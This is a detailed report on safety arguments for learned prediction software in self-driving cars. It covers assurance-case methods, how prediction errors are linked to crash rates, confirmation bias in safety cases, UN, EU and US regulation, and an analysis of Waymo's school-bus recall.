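| Search for failures | Engineers have looked hard for dangerous mistakes | Search methods, number of runs, all failures found and what was done about them | A failure for engineers to diagnose |
| Safeguards | A wrong forecast rarely leads to a crash | Drives with deliberately wrong forecasts, and counts of needless braking | An explanation of how a safeguard works |
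| Monitoring | The claims remain true on the road | Failure counts from the fleet, with limits set in advance | An incident that starts an investigation |

Engineers can therefore use a case study in the safety argument to find a hazard or explain a test, but not to support the claim about one encounter in 200,000, because chosen scenes cannot establish a rate. But if a case study shows a failure in an ordinary situation, engineers should ask whether the test sample included enough situations of that kind.

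The data claim deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that developers can overestimate safety if they do not account for poor test data or for use outside the intended conditions. Suppose every test result is correct and the predictor meets its target in the tested conditions, but 1% of real encounters fall outside those conditions and the predictor fails in 1% of those encounters. These failures alone occur in one of every 10,000 encounters, 20 times the permitted rate.

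For monitoring, developers can attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, to individual claims. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes this approach, which UL 4600 already included. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) give the example of how often a self-driving truck fails to recognise heavy snowfall, in which it is not supposed to drive. If the rate exceeds its limit, engineers look for the cause and may then restrict where the truck drives, change its sensors or revise the argument.

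Loba and colleagues also allow engineers to adjust the limit itself, since early limits rest on uncertain assumptions. This is reasonable in principle, but a company could then easily remove a violation by raising the limit. Engineers who raise a limit should have to show, from evidence other than the violation, why the old one was too strict.

### Linking prediction errors to crashes

The hardest step in the argument is showing that a given error rate in one component leads to an acceptable crash rate for the vehicle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier work lacked this step. For instance, one safety case template includes a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a sample claim that a network identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it doesn't connect the two.

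Salay and colleagues propose a template for perception that fills this gap. Engineers list the hazardous situations in which a perception error could cause a crash and work out which sequences of errors would do so. For each situation, they calculate

crash probability = P(situation) × P(error sequence in that situation) × P(crash after that sequence)

They then add up the results, with an allowance for situations missing from the list. The calculation leaves out errors that cannot cause a crash, so it avoids the main weakness of average displacement error.

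Their worked case is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a network that detects objects in lidar data ten times a second:

1. Physics and simulation show that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a crash.
2. The tracking software loses the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.
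3. In tests, the network missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. With a 99% margin for chance, the upper limits are 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the total is about 1 in 10,000.
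5. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, on average every 500 metres, and that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash.

The result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving. This upper bound is equivalent to one crash every 5,000 kilometres from a single hazard. A developer could not use it to show that the car is safe, though a probability per tenth of a second is easy to misread that way. The real rate could be far lower, because the assumptions in step 5 are deliberately pessimistic.

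Almost 90% of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes because the sample of them is small, even though the network missed a smaller share of frames there. If more testing brought the limit for crowded scenes down to 6.7%, the total would fall by a factor of about eight without any change to the network. Engineers can therefore use the calculation to choose which test to run next.

The small sample also causes an error in the other direction. Salay and colleagues calculated the margin with the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only three misses, as in the crowded scenes. The exact binomial method gives an upper limit of about 15% instead of 11%. This modest correction raises the calculated crash rate about 16-fold, to roughly one every 320 kilometres.

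The assumption that misses are independent matters even more. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a network that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the network misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, the share of missed frames rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the self-driving car crashes in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

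### Adapting the link to a predictor

For crossing traffic, the situation would be another road user entering the car's path, and the error would be a forecast that omits the entry for too long. At 40 mph, a car needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², compared with 41 metres at 5 m/s². Harder braking can therefore make up for about half a second of wrong forecasts, or five updates. The sequence becomes hazardous if six consecutive updates omit the entry, starting at the 41-metre point.

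Suppose each update has a 5% chance of failing to predict the crossing. If the errors were independent, six in a row would happen once in 64 million crossings. But successive forecasts for the same driver mostly repeat the same errors, as Uber's did in Tempe, so the chance of six wrong updates in a row could be close to 5%.

Engineers should therefore measure how often whole encounters fail rather than calculate it from errors in single updates. This requires much more data than Salay and colleagues' method, which gets its low crash probability largely by multiplying the probabilities of errors assumed to be independent.

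With their template, developers who retrain a perception network have to update only its error rates, while the list of hazards and the frequency of each situation normally stay the same. This practical advantage applies only partly to predictors, because a new predictor can also change how often situations occur, for instance by leading the planner to merge into smaller gaps.

The allowance for missing situations is also harder to justify for driverless cars. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles in the United States, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. They note that this assumes crashes caused by humans are a guide to those caused by automated systems. The crashes of two Waymo cars into the same towed pickup within minutes suggest that software can fail in ways that are unusual for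 people.

### A well-formed case with weak content

Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, wrote a safety case for the learned predictor in Baidu's open-source driving software. They identified five functions of the predictor, such as estimating a road user's future position, and considered what would happen if it performed each one wrongly. From this they derived four safety goals, including preventing rear-end collisions and collisions at intersections. The argument has 15 claims and five items of evidence.

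Its performance requirement is an average displacement error of 0.001 metres. Odu and colleagues do not derive this number, and no existing predictor comes close to it. The best learned predictor in the closed-loop tests by Bouzidi and colleagues had an average error of half a metre, 500 times as large. A car's sensors also cannot locate another vehicle to anywhere near one millimetre.

The case assumes that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that obstacles act independently of each other, although two drivers at a junction react to each other. It also assumes that nobody has detected erroneous behaviour by the predictor in operation. Odu and colleagues had no access to driving or simulation data, and they present the work as a test of a method, not as proof that the software is safe.

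Two of the paper's co-authors then rated the case on nine criteria, giving it an average of 1.28 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Most of the criteria concern the argument's form, such as whether it is clear and uses the notation properly. A case can do well on these even if its central number is impossible. Reviewers also need to check where each number came from and whether the evidence supports it.

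### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case want to conclude that the system is safe, and critics argue that this leads them to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Loba and colleagues relay a related criticism, that teams who collect evidence before structuring the argument tend to build it around what they already have. For example, a company with a million simulated merges and few recordings of cyclists might write a detailed argument about merging and a thin one about cyclists.

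This has contributed to serious accidents. Loba and colleagues cite the official review of a British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Loba and colleagues want developers to begin the safety argument in the concept phase and revise it together with the system. The team then has to say what evidence it needs before it knows what evidence it will get. Starting early also exposes impossible requirements, such as the first version of the crossing-traffic requirement. But it does not make the team less keen to reach a favourable conclusion.

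Another reply is to make doubt part of the method. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a paper by researchers at the University of Warwick and the developer Wayve, use an approach called Assurance 2.0. It requires authors to record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. They must then refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. For the claim about one failure in 200,000 encounters, the defeaters might include:

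- Developers tuned the network on some of the test encounters.
- The sample comes from streets where waiting drivers rarely pull out.
- Perception missed some road users, so nobody counted the encounters with them.

This is an improvement because each doubt leads to something engineers can check. Chen and colleagues admit that confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice remain problems. A team that writes both the claims and the doubts can choose doubts it knows how to answer.

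Chen and colleagues aim for a complete set of arguments, so they also divide the argument by development phase and then by six factors taken from factory quality control, including people, machines and materials. But like a scenario catalogue, the set can be complete only with respect to the chosen categories.

Independent reviewers would do more to reduce the bias, especially if they can run their own searches for failures and don't depend on the product team for promotion. Hawkins's example does something similar by having people outside the development team assemble the final test data. Teams can also set the pass mark and sample size before the test. A safety case without these protections may still help the engineers who wrote it, but outsiders, including regulators who require one, should give it less weight.

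### Who divides the vehicle's risk among its parts?

A different criticism, from Werling and colleagues, is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its AI parts, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In their view, those two standards do not provide a way to do this for cars that drive without constant supervision. ISO 21448 calls for such a division but is vague about the method.

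ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other standards, and Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs set elsewhere. A team responsible for a predictor could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and meet a target that has no established connection to injuries.

The standards are justified in not setting a universal limit on prediction errors. The right division depends on how cautious the planner is and where the car drives, so a single limit would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others. But the standards could still specify how developers must derive the limit and what they must disclose.

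Methods for dividing up vehicle-level targets also exist outside the standards. BMW's safety integrity framework is one, and Salay and colleagues' template includes the calculation in the safety argument. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also divides vehicle-level targets into numerical requirements for learned components. Like the failure budget, these methods all need an estimate of how often an error leads to a crash.

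An explicit division also lets engineers trade one risk against another. If the predictor cannot meet its target for crossing traffic at 40 mph, they can assign more of the acceptable risk to that hazard and less to others. They can also limit the car to 30 mph on streets with many driveways. The planner must then account for a crossing at 25 metres instead of 41, which gives the predictor another 16 metres to recognise what the other driver is doing.

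## What regulators require before and after deployment

Countries differ on whether someone outside the company must review a safety case before the car drives. In the European Union, an authority must first approve the automated driving system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts mainly on what happens after deployment. Two new UN instruments contain common requirements for both regulatory approaches, but developers must still work out how good a predictor has to be.

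### The two UN instruments

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the instruments on 24 June 2026, the date given by Gardner (2026) in *UN automated driving regulation*. They share a technical foundation but differ in legal effect, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026) explains:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
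| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | A template that each country may write into its own law |

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect until about 30 January 2027, much later than the "roughly one month" expected in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The Global Technical Regulation needed only the vote, but it has no practical effect until a country adopts it.

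Both instruments require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks from development to operation. Auditors check these processes. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, show that each test method is credible, and submit a safety case. Once the cars are in service, it must record safety-relevant data and report serious occurrences to the authority.

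The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The minutes are in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a database of vehicle regulations.

### Anticipating other road users

The EU's existing approval rules address prediction directly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the system "shall demonstrate anticipatory behaviour in interaction with other road user(s)". The text mentions pedestrians and cyclists, including hidden ones, and vehicles that cross or cut in. The requirement is meant to keep driving smooth and reduce risk before a situation becomes critical. A car that ignored the driver edging out of the driveway until it had to brake hard would arguably fail this requirement, even if it avoided the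 collision. But the regulation does not specify how early the car must respond or how often it may fail to anticipate.

The UN requirements also cover the car's behaviour. For example, the system must avoid collisions, obey traffic law and not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A British revision to the guidance on disruption, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies that joining from a slip road is normal interaction even though others may have to adapt their speed. The self-driving car in the merging example may therefore pull in ahead of the van if the van's driver only has to ease off. The car needs to predict the driver's response to determine whether easing off will be enough.

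### What a competent and careful driver would do

Both UN instruments require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must explain how they apply this benchmark. Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they may use different approaches, none of which is presumed better. A related British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs lists two, one based on a reference driver and one based on behaviour.

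A reference driver is a model of a person with a fixed reaction time and braking strength. If the model could have avoided a collision, the system should avoid it too. Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends heavily on the values chosen. At 40 km/h, a model driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 21 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the distance is about 27 metres. If a car pulls out 24 metres ahead, the collision is therefore avoidable only under the shorter reaction time.

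A reference driver who only reacts is also a poor test of prediction. A computer that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 11 metres, so it would outperform both model drivers without forecasting anything. The behaviour-based approach would be more demanding, because a careful driver who sees a car edging out slows down or moves over before it enters the lane, but it requires someone to decide how much slowing is enough.

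The EU regulation instead defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Waymo's crash statistics are relevant to that definition because they compare its cars with ordinary human drivers. They are weaker evidence that the cars meet the UN benchmark, because no comparable crash rate exists for careful drivers.

### What a developer would submit about its predictor

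EU type approval covers fully automated vehicles on predefined areas or routes, and automated parking. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and the details here come from the original text. Its application form has no separate entry for prediction, but several entries would require a developer to describe the predictor or the evidence for it:

| Entry in the application | What it would mean for a predictor |
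|---|---|
| Software architecture | Where the forecasts come from and how the planner uses them |
| Acceptance criteria | How much risk the developer allows, and how much of it may come from wrong forecasts |
| Selection of scenarios | Why the tests include these merges, driveways and cyclists and not others |
| Methods, tools and their credibility | Evidence that simulated drivers react as real ones do |
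| Results | Failures counted by a stated definition, with the number of encounters |
| Uncertainty of the results | Statistical margins, and doubts about the simulator or the sample |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and a less careful application might give only vehicle-level results. The developer could use a few chosen scenes to illustrate the selection of scenarios, but not to fill in the entries for results and uncertainty.

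The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. Where data exist, it must consider accident statistics, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. It also signs a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

### What an authority can check

An authority can audit the company's processes, review its safety argument and run its own tests. The European Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), has published guidance on the tests that approval authorities conduct. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers confirmatory testing and the credibility of simulators under the UN rules.

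These tests cannot establish a low failure rate. If an authority stages 50 independent merges and the car handles all of them, the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above about 6%, while the illustrative budget allowed one in 200,000. The tests are more useful for checking the developer's evidence. After the software is frozen, the authority could choose merges from the developer's simulation results, including some that the simulated car only just passed, and stage them on a track. If several go differently on the track than in simulation, the authority has reason to doubt the thousands of simulated merges it cannot repeat.

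The authority could also ask for every prediction failure in a random sample and read them. Neither check requires it to understand the network's internals.

The EU regulation lists 17 kinds of occurrence that the car must record, such as a collision, the start of emergency braking or a system failure. Each record must include the reason, date, time, position and software version. The list does not include the predictor's forecasts, so after a crash an investigator would need the company's own logs to find out whether the predictor expected the other driver to wait.

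Systems without a separate predictor are harder to examine. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group that end-to-end systems raise concerns about whether people can see how they make decisions, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

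In-service reporting could supply some of the missing evidence, especially if it covers near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission presented a test of indicators for such events in the same month, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.832 for time to collision. These indicators measure how the car drives, so an authority that wanted early warning that a predictor had become worse would also need a count of mispredictions.

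### American rules apply mostly after deployment

No US federal authority approves a self-driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover the vehicle and its equipment. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs such as driverless cars. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving itself was in force as of May 2026.

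NHTSA is updating its guidance, which is voluntary, and is accepting comments until the end of July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, testing and monitoring after deployment. The agency also asked for comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start incorporating an adopted regulation into national law, and must notify the World Forum in writing if they cannot.

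The binding federal duties start when something goes wrong. Companies must report certain crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The agency can open an investigation, demand information and assess whether a defect requires a recall. A company can also recall its cars before it has a final remedy. Waymo did this over flooded roads, with tighter weather limits and updated maps as interim measures (NHTSA, 2026).

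States control access to their roads. California requires permits for driverless cars, and its November 2026 decision to ban Waymo from freeways did not depend on a federal finding.

The American approach lets companies deploy without waiting for regulatory approval, and it produces evidence from real traffic. But it also exposes the public to faulty predictors before any regulator has examined them. Approval in advance reduces that exposure only if the authority finds the fault, and it may not if the fault first appears in a later software update.

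### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall began with such an update. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), connects this to prediction:

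1. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses.
2. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September.
3. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

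Waymo does not say that the forecasts became less accurate. The new method may have triggered the wrong response even if it was better on average, for example at recognising that a bus was about to leave. A developer that compared only displacement errors before and after the update could easily have missed the problem.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo recorded the first event on 22 September, installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. The fix stopped the car from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but does not say that it reversed the change to the predictor.

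Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* notes that the Austin school district had reported another violation on 1 December. The NTSB is investigating two more violations that occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

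In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused these later incidents, so they may not involve the predictor.

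### Did the remedy work?

"Most incidents came after the fix" sounds like proof that it failed, but the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after the fix. NHTSA has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny (2026) points out, so this table assumes 100 incidents spread over those 59 weeks:

| Incidents after the fix | Weekly rate before | Weekly rate after | Change |
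|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.4 | 1.2 | Down 73% |
| 85 | 1.7 | 1.7 | None |
| 95 | 0.6 | 1.9 | More than tripled |

All three rows are consistent with the word "most". Weeks are also a crude measure of exposure, because schools close in summer and the number of cars changes. NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed illegally.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts on it, and the first event in Waymo's report did not lead to one. The company's recordings would be better evidence. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation.

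A remedy that prevents three quarters of the violations makes children safer but might still not be enough, because the law requires every driver to stop every time. NHTSA therefore has to examine each remaining incident as well as compare rates. The remedy was incomplete if these incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones, but if the cause is different, the original repair may have worked and Waymo needs another one.

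### Fixed pass marks or flexible safety cases

Stopping for a school bus suits a fixed test, because the correct behaviour is clear and an observer can see whether the car stops. The EU regulation already sets fixed limits for some measurable behaviour. For example, a car stopping because of a fault should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except in severe failures.

The strongest reason for more such limits is that companies otherwise help set their own standard. A manufacturer that chooses its acceptance criteria, its scenarios and its interpretation of "competent and careful" can make a weak predictor look acceptable without stating anything false. Authorities may also differ in how critically they read a safety case. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries accept each other's approvals, so a developer could apply to the most lenient authority. The UN's guidance document is meant to make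 decisions more uniform, but the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them.

However, a minimum score for the predictor itself would be easy to get wrong. If regulators required a soft mAP of at least 0.4 on a public benchmark, Knoche and colleagues' network would pass or fail depending only on the method used to pick six paths from its output, so a developer could turn a failure into a pass without making the car any safer. The right minimum also depends on the planner, and an end-to-end system may have no forecast to score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN approach avoids "a single, bright-line performance metric", which is the right choice for predictors.

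Fixed tests of the whole car avoid most of these problems, but they cannot establish a low failure rate, and neither can an authority's staged merges. Developers would also have to repeat the fixed tests for every release. Waymo's software from before August 2025 could have legitimately passed a school-bus test, but the result would have been out of date by mid-September.

A sensible compromise would be for regulators to set the rules for evidence and let developers set the limits on prediction errors in their safety cases. Regulators could require developers to define a failure before testing, derive the permitted failure rate from a vehicle-level risk target, report all failures with the number of encounters, and repeat the analysis when the predictor changes. They could also add fixed tests for behaviour with one clearly correct answer. Developers would remain free to choose their designs,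 and authorities could compare their safety arguments more easily.

China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds further provisions. The resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

A Dutch proposal to the UN would instead regulate AI through a company's processes for data, model development, testing and change control, without AI test procedures for individual products or new approvals for model updates. Authorities would not have to review every retrained network, which they probably could not do anyway. But the proposal would rely on the company's own checks to catch an update like Waymo's, whose effect on school buses became known only once the cars were on the road. The UN group responsible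 for amending the two instruments has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.
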